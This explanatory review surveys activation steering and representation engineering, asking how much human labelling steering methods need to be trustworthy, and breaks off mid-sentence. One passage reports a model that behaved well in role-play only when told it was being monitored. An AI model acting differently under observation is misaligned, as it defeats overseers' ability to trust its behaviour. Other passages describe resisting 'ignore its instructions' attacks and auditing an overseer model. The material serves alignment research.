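# How much human labelling do methods that control a model's internal states need to be trustworthy?

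## How a model's internal states are read and changed, and where human judgement enters

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can read and change while it is running. Activation steering changes these numbers to alter the model's behaviour, for example to make it answer more honestly or flatter its user less. It changes neither the request, as prompting does, nor the model's weights (the numbers set by training), as fine-tuning does. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers on representation engineering, a broader term that also covers some changes to the weights. The review divides the work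 into two steps: finding out how the model represents a concept, then using that knowledge to change the model's behaviour.

To find a concept such as honesty inside a model, a method must link a pattern of numbers to that concept. How much of that link people supply varies by method. Some methods start from hundreds of examples that people have labelled as honest or dishonest. Others start from two opposite words, a list of concepts, or unlabelled text, in which case the patterns are named only at the end. Researchers disagree about how little human input a method can use and still be trustworthy. The answer depends on what counts as human input and on what a method must do to be trusted.

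### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and 48 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Each block adds its output to the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel that the blocks read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

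An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the list has 5,376 entries, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). These entries locate a point in a space with 5,376 dimensions, just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper. Each layer adds to the list and passes the result on, so a change at layer 14 can affect the words the model produces.

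### A concept as a direction

Most steering methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sets out a version in which a concept's strength in an activation is the activation's projection onto the concept's direction, meaning how far the activation lies along that direction. Researchers often also assume that concepts that do not interfere with each other logically can be changed separately. If both assumptions held exactly, an engineer could make a model more honest without changing its politeness or its arithmetic.

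That is a strong assumption. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a more practical difficulty. In some cases, the activations for the two sides of a concept overlap considerably along the line between their averages, even though a classifier can separate them fairly well. Other researchers have proposed clusters, circles and curved surfaces instead of straight lines. Even so, Wehner and colleagues found that adding a vector remains the most popular way to steer.

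### Reading with a probe, changing with a steering vector

A probe reads a concept from an activation without changing it. The simplest probe is a direction w, and its score for an activation h is w·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A high score means that the concept is probably present.

An experimenter steers a model by adding a steering vector v to an activation h, and the model continues computing from h + v. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use h + a‖h‖w, where w has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. With a = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation.

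Researchers often steer a model with a direction that works as a probe. Sadeghi and Becker tested this practice in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and positive and negative reviews from Yelp. For each concept, they computed a range of directions, from one that accounts for how widely the examples scatter within each class to the plain difference between the two class averages. They compared the directions at an equal side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

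The best probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference between averages. But when steering for truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as far as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well. A probe can rely on any feature that tends to accompany the concept in the examples, and changing that feature may not change the model's behaviour. High accuracy on labelled examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction will control behaviour.

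### A small example with numbers

Suppose that activations had two entries instead of thousands. Three contrast pairs, each a prompt in an honest and a dishonest version, give these activations:

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 5) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |

The mean of the differences is ((2 + 3 + 1)/3, (1 + 0 + 2)/3) = (2, 1). This is the steering vector.

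Suppose a new prompt produces the activation (1, 2). Adding the vector at strength 1 gives (3, 3), and adding it at strength 3 gives (1 + 6, 2 + 3) = (7, 5). When the same vector is used as a probe, the honest examples score 11, 11 and 9, and the dishonest ones score 6, 5 and 5. The new activation scores 4, on the dishonest side. Strength 1 raises its score to 9, within the honest range, and strength 3 raises it to 19, far above any of the examples.

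Real models show a similar pattern. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes early work on GPT-2 in which researchers pushed the sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment. Strengths of 0.5 and 1 had no effect. A strength of 1.5 produced "bitter and bitter", and a stronger push produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter". Researchers have to find the useful range by trial, and strength values do not carry over between papers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, for example, uses a strength of 4, but multiplies it by vectors with an average length of 4,664.

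Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that adding the mean difference brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than any other constant shift. In the example, adding (2, 1) leaves squared distances of 0, 2 and 2, while adding (3, 0) leaves 2, 0 and 8. The proof covers only distances between activations, so whether the shift produces good behaviour has to be tested by experiment. Im and Li tested this on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the mean difference performed best on all seven.

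A common alternative is principal component analysis, which picks the direction along which the differences vary most. For the same examples and labels, this gives (1, −1), about 72 degrees away from (2, 1), and the calculation does not determine which end of that direction is which.

The labels matter just as much. If somebody swaps the two labels in pair 3, the mean becomes (4/3, −1/3), which is shorter than the correct mean and points about 41 degrees away from it. If somebody swaps the labels in all three pairs, the mean becomes (−2, −1), which points in exactly the opposite direction from the correct one.

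### Where people decide something

Human judgement can enter at seven points:

- Which concept to look for. Even this choice can start from a machine's output. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, drew 500 concepts from a catalogue of features that sparse autoencoders, networks that find recurring patterns in activations without labels, had produced.
- What to call it, and what its opposite is. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as love and hate. It also mentions indifference as an opposite of love, and that choice would give a different vector.
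- Which examples to use. They can come from an existing dataset, from people who write them, or from a model. In *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a language model generates and filters clue words for a pair such as "bank" and "treasury", so nobody has to write the prompts.
- What label each example gets.
- Which end of the direction is positive. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trains a method whose +1 end may turn out honest or dishonest depending on the random seed. A small validation set settles the matter afterwards.
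- Where to push, and how hard. This covers the layer, the tokens and the strength. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their main layers in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth. Im and Li picked the strength from six values on a validation set.
- How to measure success. Options include multiple-choice accuracy, a rating of free text by people, and a rating by another model.

Some of these decisions are harder to see than others. A method may train without labels but still need labelled cases to choose its sign or strength, and a reader who looks only at the training data will miss those cases.

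Four broad approaches leave different decisions to people. In the first, the experimenter averages differences between labelled pairs, as in the example above; contrastive activation addition is the best-known case. The second starts with two opposite words, which a template turns into prompts. Clark counts "exactly two human choices" in making the training signal. The third uses a method such as a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features, which people or models then name. The fourth starts with a fixed list of concepts. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves one slot in a sparse autoencoder for each concept, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a direction for each concept into the language model itself.

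| Decision | Labelled pairs | Two opposite words | Naming afterwards | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which concept | People, at the start | People, at the start | People, from what the method found | People, for the whole list |
| Its name | People | People: the two words | People or a model, at the end | People, in the list |
| Which examples | A dataset, people or a model | Filled-in templates | Ordinary text in bulk | Text that covers the list |
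| A label on each example | Yes, from people or a model | No | Not in training; sometimes for naming | Often, but people need not write it |
| Which end is positive | The labels settle it | The words, or a check on a few cases | People or a model, from the effect | The list and its labels settle it |
| Layer, strength, measure of success | People | People | People | People |

### Human labels and machine labels

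Labels can come from people or models, and papers do not always distinguish between them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method in its title, used both. Most of its questions came from a human-written collection, but GPT-4 generated the questions on hallucination and refusal and rated the free-text answers. Clark nevertheless places the method among those that need human-labelled pairs.

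Yang, Jiang and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 write 72 contrast pairs for each of 500 concepts, 36,000 in all. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored whether the steered answers expressed the concept. The methods that learn from these pairs are supervised in the usual sense, although no person labelled the pairs. As a control, the researchers also shuffled the examples before taking the mean difference, so that the calculation stayed the same but no longer used the judgement of which examples expressed the concept.

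Researchers sometimes use a rule to assign labels. To find a direction for "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker sampled six answers to each question from the model and compared them with the dataset's answer key. They labelled a question unknown if none of the six was right. The label therefore depends on the model and on how many answers the researchers sampled.

Machine labels are not equivalent to human labels. Wehner and colleagues warn that examples from a model can bring in that model's biases and errors, so that the two halves of a pair differ in more than the concept. Human labels don't guarantee a clean pair either, but the source of the labels determines who can be asked about a doubtful case and whether labelling can continue once the material is too hard for people to judge. For any method, it is therefore useful to count separately the labels from people, the labels from models, and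 the labels used only for tuning or testing.

### Four tests of trust

A method for controlling a model's internal states is trustworthy to the extent that it changes the intended concept, leaves other concepts alone, works on new kinds of input, and, when it fails, does so in a way people can notice.

The first of these needs more than a visible change in the output. If a vector for honesty makes a model blunt, some raters will score its answers as more honest. Yang, Jiang and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini rate the target concept from 0 to 2, and separately rate fluency and relevance to the instruction. The separate ratings catch broken text, but this method would not detect bluntness mistaken for honesty unless the rater could tell the two apart.

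Side effects are common. The same researchers compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, measuring areas such as knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Whenever an activation steering method produced the target concept more strongly than a model-written prompt, it also caused greater side effects overall. Their summary gives each side effect equal weight, so a user who cares mostly about one could rank the methods differently.

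A method's side effects can get worse on new kinds of input even when its target effect holds. On the smaller Gemma model, the mean difference raised the concept score by 0.31 points both on English prompts and on prompts in four other languages, but the loss in relevance to the instruction grew from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages. Anyone who tracked only the concept score would have missed this larger loss.

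Noticing a failure is the hardest of the four to measure. Repetition such as "taste is bitter taste is bitter" is easy to spot, but a fluent answer with the wrong concept in it can go unnoticed, and an average can hide damage. Im and Li looked separately at the questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. On corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the mean difference scored best overall but lowered the probability of the target answer by 44 percentage points on those questions. They could see this only because they had a label for every test question.

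## The view that labelled examples are needed

Researchers who favour supervision argue that labels are needed in training as well as in testing. Activations vary with many features of a text, such as its topic, length, tone and language, and nothing in the activations themselves identifies which difference corresponds to honesty. People have to supply that link, most directly by sorting examples into those that show the concept and those that do not. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for training on labelled prompts, arguing that unsupervised methods find many features but that it is hard to isolate the one that represents a chosen concept, such as harmfulness.

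Labels also determine which end of a direction represents the presence of a concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes three methods for finding a steering vector. All three start from prompts labelled 1 (concept present) or 0 (concept absent) and orient the vector so that higher scores go with the label 1.

Labels alone are not enough, though. If the honest examples in a dataset are also shorter, a vector for brevity fits the labels as well as a vector for honesty does.

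### Averages, probes and recursive feature machines

Contrastive activation addition is the simplest of the supervised methods. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it to a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. The steps were:

1. Take a question with two answers, one that matches the behaviour and one that does not. For honesty, the question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the matching answer and "No" as the other.
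2. Append each answer to the question in turn, run the model, and record the activation at the answer token in layer 13.
3. Average the differences between the matching and non-matching activations, as in the earlier example with three pairs.
4. When the model answers a new question, add the result at the same layer, in most of the experiments at strength 1.

Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so the subtraction removes much of what the question contributes, but not the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" were the honest answer throughout the dataset, the method could produce a vector for agreeing.

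A supervised probe uses the same labels to fit a direction w. It computes the score w·h for each activation h, converts the score into a probability, and adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. This w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Because it also depends on how the examples scatter, it can classify better than the mean difference, but Sadeghi and Becker found that it can steer worse.

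Beaglehole and colleagues use a recursive feature machine, which can also learn concepts that no straight boundary separates. It starts from a formula for how similar two activations x and z are:

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards that distance. At first, all directions count equally. The algorithm then repeats two steps. It fits a predictor of the labels, which is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Then it calculates which small change to each training example's activation would alter the prediction fastest, and rebuilds M from these changes so that the influential directions count for more. After the last round, the direction with the most weight in M (its top eigenvector) becomes the steering vector for that layer.

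The researchers compared this method with four others by steering two models to translate Python programs into JavaScript and having GPT-4o rate the results. The recursive feature machine did best overall, and the two regression methods also beat the mean difference and principal component analysis, which produced no valid translations. To check the ratings, the researchers tested 15 programs with top marks by hand, and 14 of them ran and passed at least five tests. All five methods succeeded at translating between human languages, with similar ratings, so the advantage of supervision depends on the concept.

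The paper classes the mean difference as unsupervised. Nobody can compute it, however, without knowing which group each example belongs to.

### Training a vector through the model

Other methods adjust the vector until the model's text changes in the intended way. The simplest, called a supervised steering vector, uses a set of example responses that all contain the concept. It adds a vector to the model's activations, and training changes that vector in small steps to make the example responses more probable.

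Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which trains one vector w for both detection and steering. For each token, it computes the detection score w·h and sets negative scores to zero. It averages the k highest scores in the text and adds w to every activation, with that average as the strength. Training minimises

−log P(response) + c × (sum of the scores outside the top k)

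The first term falls as the example response becomes more probable. The second term, weighted by c, keeps the scores on all other tokens low, so that w picks out a few relevant tokens.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, call their version Reference-free Preference Steering. It has two goals. With the vector added, the response containing the concept should be more probable than the ordinary one. With the vector's direction removed from the activations, the order should reverse. For the first goal, the method computes

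Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ) − (1/|y|) log p(y)

Here yᶜ is the response with the concept, y is the ordinary response, |yᶜ| and |y| are their lengths, and p is the probability under the steered model. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when yᶜ is much less probable than y under the unsteered model. Δ⁻ is the corresponding quantity for the second goal, and training maximises log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

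An earlier method, BiPO, keeps the steered model close to the original by comparing the two at each step. Wu and colleagues drop this comparison because steering often aims at text that the original model would hardly ever write, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer to a programming question.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare such methods on the same concepts. They used 500 concepts per layer, at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters.

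AxBench builds the training set for each concept from a short description. GPT-4o-mini writes 72 responses that include the concept, and the model under test writes 72 ordinary responses, which serve as negative examples for every concept. The first set is labelled positive because GPT-4o-mini was prompted to include the concept, so no human has to judge the responses. A full training set costs less than a cent. Someone adding their own concept would need to write only the one-line description. AxBench took its descriptions from a machine-written catalogue of sparse autoencoder features.

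The benchmark scores detection and steering separately. The detection test uses about 72 further texts per concept. Some are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in another sense, such as "bank" meaning a lender when the concept is rivers. The score is the probability that a random positive text ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

To test steering, each method generates responses to ten instructions at 14 steering strengths. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives 0. Five of the instructions are used to choose the best strength, and the reported score comes from the other five.

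| Method | What it uses | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes activations) | Positive examples | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | Positive examples | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes added weights) | Positive examples | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
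| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | Description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by labels | Labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Examples in random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component analysis | Positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Positive examples | 0.912 | 0.026 |
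| Word counts | Labelled examples | 0.914 | – |

The scores are averages over the four layers, except for full fine-tuning. Two further methods that trace a classifier's output back to individual tokens scored below 0.5 on detection.

The most direct evidence on the need for labels comes from comparing the mean difference with principal component analysis. Both methods compute a direction from the same kind of activations, but only the mean difference uses labels that mark examples as positive or negative. The mean difference scored 0.942 on detection, while principal component analysis scored 0.652. When Wu and colleagues also gave principal component analysis the negative examples, unlabelled, its result did not change significantly, so the extra text did not make up for the missing labels.

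Labelled examples also improved detection with sparse autoencoders. When the researchers used them to choose a feature, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The gap between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which had nearly the best detection score but a lower steering score than a feature chosen by its description alone. The researchers also accept that the sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because the catalogue's descriptions tend to cover individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

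The high detection scores also call for caution. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's examples contain telltale words. A vector could do well on this test by tracking a few of them.

In AxBench, prompting steered best, and it uses no labelled examples. The paper is therefore weak evidence for collecting labels if a user only wants a model to mention a concept. AxBench also relies on judgements beyond its training labels. Choosing a steering strength for one concept takes 210 machine judgements (70 responses rated on three scales), compared with 144 training labels.

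Preference training narrowed the gap with prompting. In the later paper, Wu and colleagues report that a single vector scored 0.756 at layer 10 of the smaller Gemma 2 model, where prompting scored 0.698. At layer 20, prompting led by 0.731 to 0.606. Prompting also led on larger models, by 1.075 to 0.892 at the better of two layers in a model with 9 billion parameters, and by 1.547 to 1.269 in a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion. The 27-billion-parameter test used 100 concepts and longer responses, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

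The two papers also suggest that scores depend heavily on the training procedure. In the first study, a supervised steering vector scored 0.072 at layer 10 of the smaller model. In the second, a vector trained to make the same kind of responses more probable scored 0.663. The researchers in the second study varied the vector's strength during training and searched for good settings, but added no human labels.

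Vectors have one clear advantage over prompts in these experiments, which is that they work better when users tell the model to ignore its instructions. Wu and colleagues tested this by using both methods to stop models from following 20 simple rules, such as including a telephone number. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the preference-trained vector scored 0.734 and the better of two prompts scored 0.275. Without such attacks, prompts suppressed concepts better.

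### How many examples are enough

Beaglehole and colleagues write that their method needs "as few as 64 labeled training prompts per concept", but the training sets for two of their hallucination tests held more than 10,000 examples each. In its account of the research, UC San Diego says that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

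The source of the labels also varies within this work. To find a direction for sentiment, Beaglehole and colleagues used the one-to-five ratings that Amazon customers had given to appliances. These are human labels, although nobody made them for this purpose. Because the ratings included intermediate grades, the researchers could steer reviews towards moderate opinions as well as extreme ones.

In contrastive activation addition, using more pairs makes the vector more stable. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely, while repeated samples of 200 to 500 gave almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors from smaller samples with one from 500 pairs for each of 36 datasets.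 For most datasets, the similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures are probably slightly too high because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs. A stable vector can also represent more than the intended concept, since a dataset in which the honest answers are also brief will produce a stable vector that mixes honesty with brevity.

Some vectors need only one example. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a method that trains a vector to make a chosen piece of text more or less probable after a single prompt. One test used a model that had learned to behave well in role-play scenarios only when told that it was being monitored. The best vector was trained on one prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding it reversed the model's choice in 93.4% of the well-behaved cases, and subtracting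 it did so in 83.4% of the harmful ones. An earlier attempt with contrastive activation addition had not found a vector that worked in both directions.

However, results varied a great deal with the choice of prompt, and someone has to work out which vectors are good. The post suggests inspecting the output on a few validation examples. This approach still needs labels, though perhaps only a handful, to select vectors rather than to train them.

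In another experiment in the post, a Gemma model often corrects itself after a false statement, with words such as "Just kidding!". Vectors trained on a single example to suppress this behaviour removed the phrase, but the model still switched to the correct facts without warning. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the experimenter wanted to remove the phrase or the correction itself, and one target phrase does not specify which. A vector from contrastive activation addition, which uses more examples, had the same effect, so adding examples does not necessarily remove the ambiguity.

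*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) removes the work of writing pairs but still needs a dataset with an answer key, although it describes its method as free of human intervention. The model first generates answers to the training questions. If it outputs "London" as the capital of France, one version of the method uses "Paris" from the key as the positive example and "London" as the negative one. The method then averages the differences as usual and searches for the best layer and strength on a validation set, which also needs an answer key. In some cases people had already done the labelling, as with the questions on social bias, which come from a benchmark that its creators describe as hand-built.

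Cui and Chen tested the method on three models with 12 to 2,400 training questions and found that more data helped only moderately. The versions that learn from the model's own answers raised accuracy by 10.1% on bias, 5.2% on morality, and 34.8% on questions about truthfulness and sycophancy. These versions brought no consistent gain on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The validation labels covered only the target task, so they could not reveal harm to the model's other abilities. For sycophancy, the search chose strengths as high as 32. The vector would have passed a check of the sycophancy score alone, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 21 percentage points on average.

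### Vectors that push the wrong way

A steering vector can fail on many inputs even when it is computed from plenty of labelled pairs. Braun and colleagues used 36 datasets on the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, with 250 pairs to compute each vector and 500 questions to test it. They measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the answer that matched the target behaviour. The average shift was in the intended direction, but on about a third of all test questions, steering made the matching answer less likely relative to the non-matching one. This share ranged from 3% for the best dataset to 50% for the worst.

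Changing the prompt format did not solve the problem. The researchers tried seven formats, which varied in whether they included an answer, an instruction, or five worked examples. No format was clearly better. Yet vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, or angles between about 86 and 31 degrees.

Directional agreement among the training pairs helps predict which behaviours a vector will control reliably. It is the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. In the earlier example with three honest and dishonest pairs, the values are 1, 0.89 and 0.80, so the pairs largely agree. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the six datasets that responded best to steering had high agreement. In the six that responded worst, the differences scattered widely, and some were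 at right angles to the vector.

The other measurement is how well the two groups separate along the vector:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

The means and variances are those of the scores for the positive and negative examples. In the small example, the mean scores are 10.3 and 5.3, the variances are 0.89 and 0.22, and d′ is about 6.7, which is a very clear separation. Datasets with higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. The results were similar with two other ways of drawing the line between the groups. The thesis's explanation is that a single added vector is too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent along a straight line.

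The two studies share a lead author, a model and multiple-choice datasets, so they do not independently confirm each other. If the result holds more widely, experimenters could also use labelled pairs to screen behaviours before steering, by computing both measurements and setting aside the behaviours on which the pairs disagree.

The labelled examples may cause part of the trouble. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* that labelled sets also add irrelevant features to the concept vector, especially for complex concepts. In tests of six concepts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering with the mean-difference vector raised the share of responses with the intended behaviour by at most 38 percentage points, for product reviews, and lowered it by 2 points for sentiment in tweets.

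They then used a sparse autoencoder to amplify the features that best distinguished the two labelled groups, and recomputed the vectors. Success rates for probes and mean differences rose by 2 to 16 points. With 50 test prompts per concept, a 2-point gain is a difference of one response, and the new method had extra settings to tune. The larger gains still suggest that the same labels can yield a better vector.

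### Tokens and layers

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) give stronger evidence that labels are not the only limit in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They tested 512 concepts in five classes: fears, love of particular places, personas, academic experts and moods. They built the training prompts from 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. Whether a prompt has the instruction determines its label, so a person needs to write only one sentence per concept.

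Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, and the researchers computed vectors from the activations at each token in turn. They changed only the token, keeping the same examples, labels and algorithm (a recursive feature machine). The share of fear concepts they could steer ranged from 9.3% to 74.5% depending on the token. The token that an earlier study had used throughout worked for 99% of moods but about 10% of fears.

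| Concept class | Token used in the earlier study | Best fixed token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Love of places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The last column shows the researchers' own method. Attention weights measure how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. At each layer, the method picks the token with the highest attention weight on the instruction. This change alone raised the share of steerable concepts from 49.3% to 78.2%.

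Davarmanesh and colleagues then changed the labels. An instruction to act like someone afraid of snakes matters a lot for the question "What is your greatest fear?" and very little for "What color is the sky?", but the usual labels mark both prompts as 1. The researchers replaced the 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. The share of steerable concepts rose above 90%.

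On a sample of 25 concepts, steering also worked much better in the layers with the most attention to the instruction than in those with the least. Steering every layer worked best in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, steering around 70 layers worked best, but steering about half of the layers worked nearly as well.

These results suggest that some of the behaviours that resisted steering in Braun and colleagues' experiments might have responded to a vector from elsewhere in the model, since most of those experiments used vectors from only one layer and one token position. Nobody has shown this for their 36 datasets, and counting steerable concepts is a more lenient test than counting the questions on which a vector backfires. For the 512 concepts, however, most of the improvement came from information the model had already computed, and none of it required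 more human labels.

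## The view that naming the two ends of a scale is enough

Davarmanesh and colleagues got most of their improvement from information the model had already computed. Some researchers go further and argue that if a model already represents honesty, people need only name the two ends of the scale, "honest" and "dishonest", because the model's different reactions to the two words can supply the training signal. Clark, an independent researcher, makes a detailed case for this view with AntiPaSTO, a method released in January 2026 and revised in May.

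### The case against labels

Clark's main objection to labelling a model's outputs is that the labels become targets. If training rewards answers that people rate highly, the model may learn to give such answers whether or not they are honest. People also cannot label outputs that they are unable to judge. Zou, Phan and colleagues had already pointed out in *Representation Engineering* (2023) that unlabelled examples avoid annotators' biases, which they considered important for finding "superhuman representations".

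Several proposals for supervising advanced AI have one model check another, and Clark wants a way to audit the model doing the checking. An auditor could push that model towards honesty, ask it pointed questions, and see whether its answers change. Clark wants the method to work on internal states, need no human preference labels, and still work in situations unlike its training data. Instructions alone may not be enough. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) found that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a chatbot, were ineffective at changing which values GPT-4-turbo favoured in moral dilemmas.

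The argument about targets applies mainly to methods that train repeatedly against labels. Contrastive activation addition only takes an average, so the model has no chance to adapt to the labels. Clark also argues, more modestly, that methods with and without output labels should fail in different ways. If both indicate that a model is honest, that is more reassuring than either result alone.

### From one pair of prompts to a template

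The idea of starting from two opposite prompts goes back to 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model on two prompts of equal length, subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, and used the difference as a steering vector. They described the method in *Activation Addition*, an earlier version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.

In one test on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, researchers subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and used the difference to steer the model. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions of a neutral sentence contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. Nobody labelled any examples, but the researchers chose the prompts and the nine words that counted as wedding-related, and they usually searched for the best layer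 and steering strength.

With a single pair, any accidental difference between the two prompts goes into the vector. Zou and colleagues used many texts instead. In their method, linear artificial tomography, they put each text into a template that asked the model to consider how much of a concept, such as honesty, the text contained. They recorded the activation at the last token, took the differences in activation between pairs of texts, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of those differences. To study a behaviour such as lying, they used two versions of a prompt, one that called for the behaviour and one that did not.

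*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the last step can also use a supervised probe, so the same procedure works with or without labels. Zou and colleagues avoided labels by default and reported that their unsupervised approach raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the unsteered model. The method performs much worse across a wide range of concepts, as the AxBench results showed.

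The wording of the template mattered a great deal. Zou and colleagues found that with the template, even unlabelled text could produce a clear response, while vivid examples without it did not guarantee one. Their method therefore requires people to judge how to word the template instead of judging individual examples.

*AutoLexSteer* automates part of that judgement for pairs of words. It prompts the model to guess a word from a list of clues. The clues for "bank" are money, finance, teller and account, and those for "treasury" are money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep the topic the same, so the difference should come from the others. A model writes the clues, but it still starts from words in WordNet, a dictionary-like database that people compiled.

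### How AntiPaSTO learns from two words

AntiPaSTO starts from pairs of prompts such as "You are honest. What is the capital of France?" and "You are dishonest. What is the capital of France?" The model reads each prompt but does not answer. Clark reports that the two activations at the last token are about 95% identical. If the model continued, it might answer "Paris" to the first prompt and "Berlin" to the second, so Clark argues that the difference between the activations must contain everything that selects one answer over the other.

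That argument is too strong for a middle layer, because later layers can still attend to the word "honest" or "dishonest" in the prompt. Clark acknowledges that the method leaves out information the model gets from earlier tokens in this way.

Earlier label-free methods take an average or a principal component of such differences. AntiPaSTO instead trains an adapter, a small set of additional numbers that modifies some of the model's weight matrices while the model runs. The method is therefore between activation steering and fine-tuning. When the adapter's setting α is 0, the model is unchanged, and at +1 and −1 the adapter should push the model in opposite directions.

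Any weight matrix W can be written as USVᵀ, where V holds a set of input directions, S holds the factor by which the matrix scales each one, and U holds the matching output directions. The adapter changes this to

W′(α) = U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ

Training learns the changes in scale, ΔS, and a rotation R(α). The rotation at −1 exactly undoes the rotation at +1.

To train the adapter, the method first calculates d₀, the average honest activation minus the average dishonest one, with the adapter off. It repeats the calculation with α at +1 and −1. The changes from d₀ are δ₊ and δ₋, and the central quantity is

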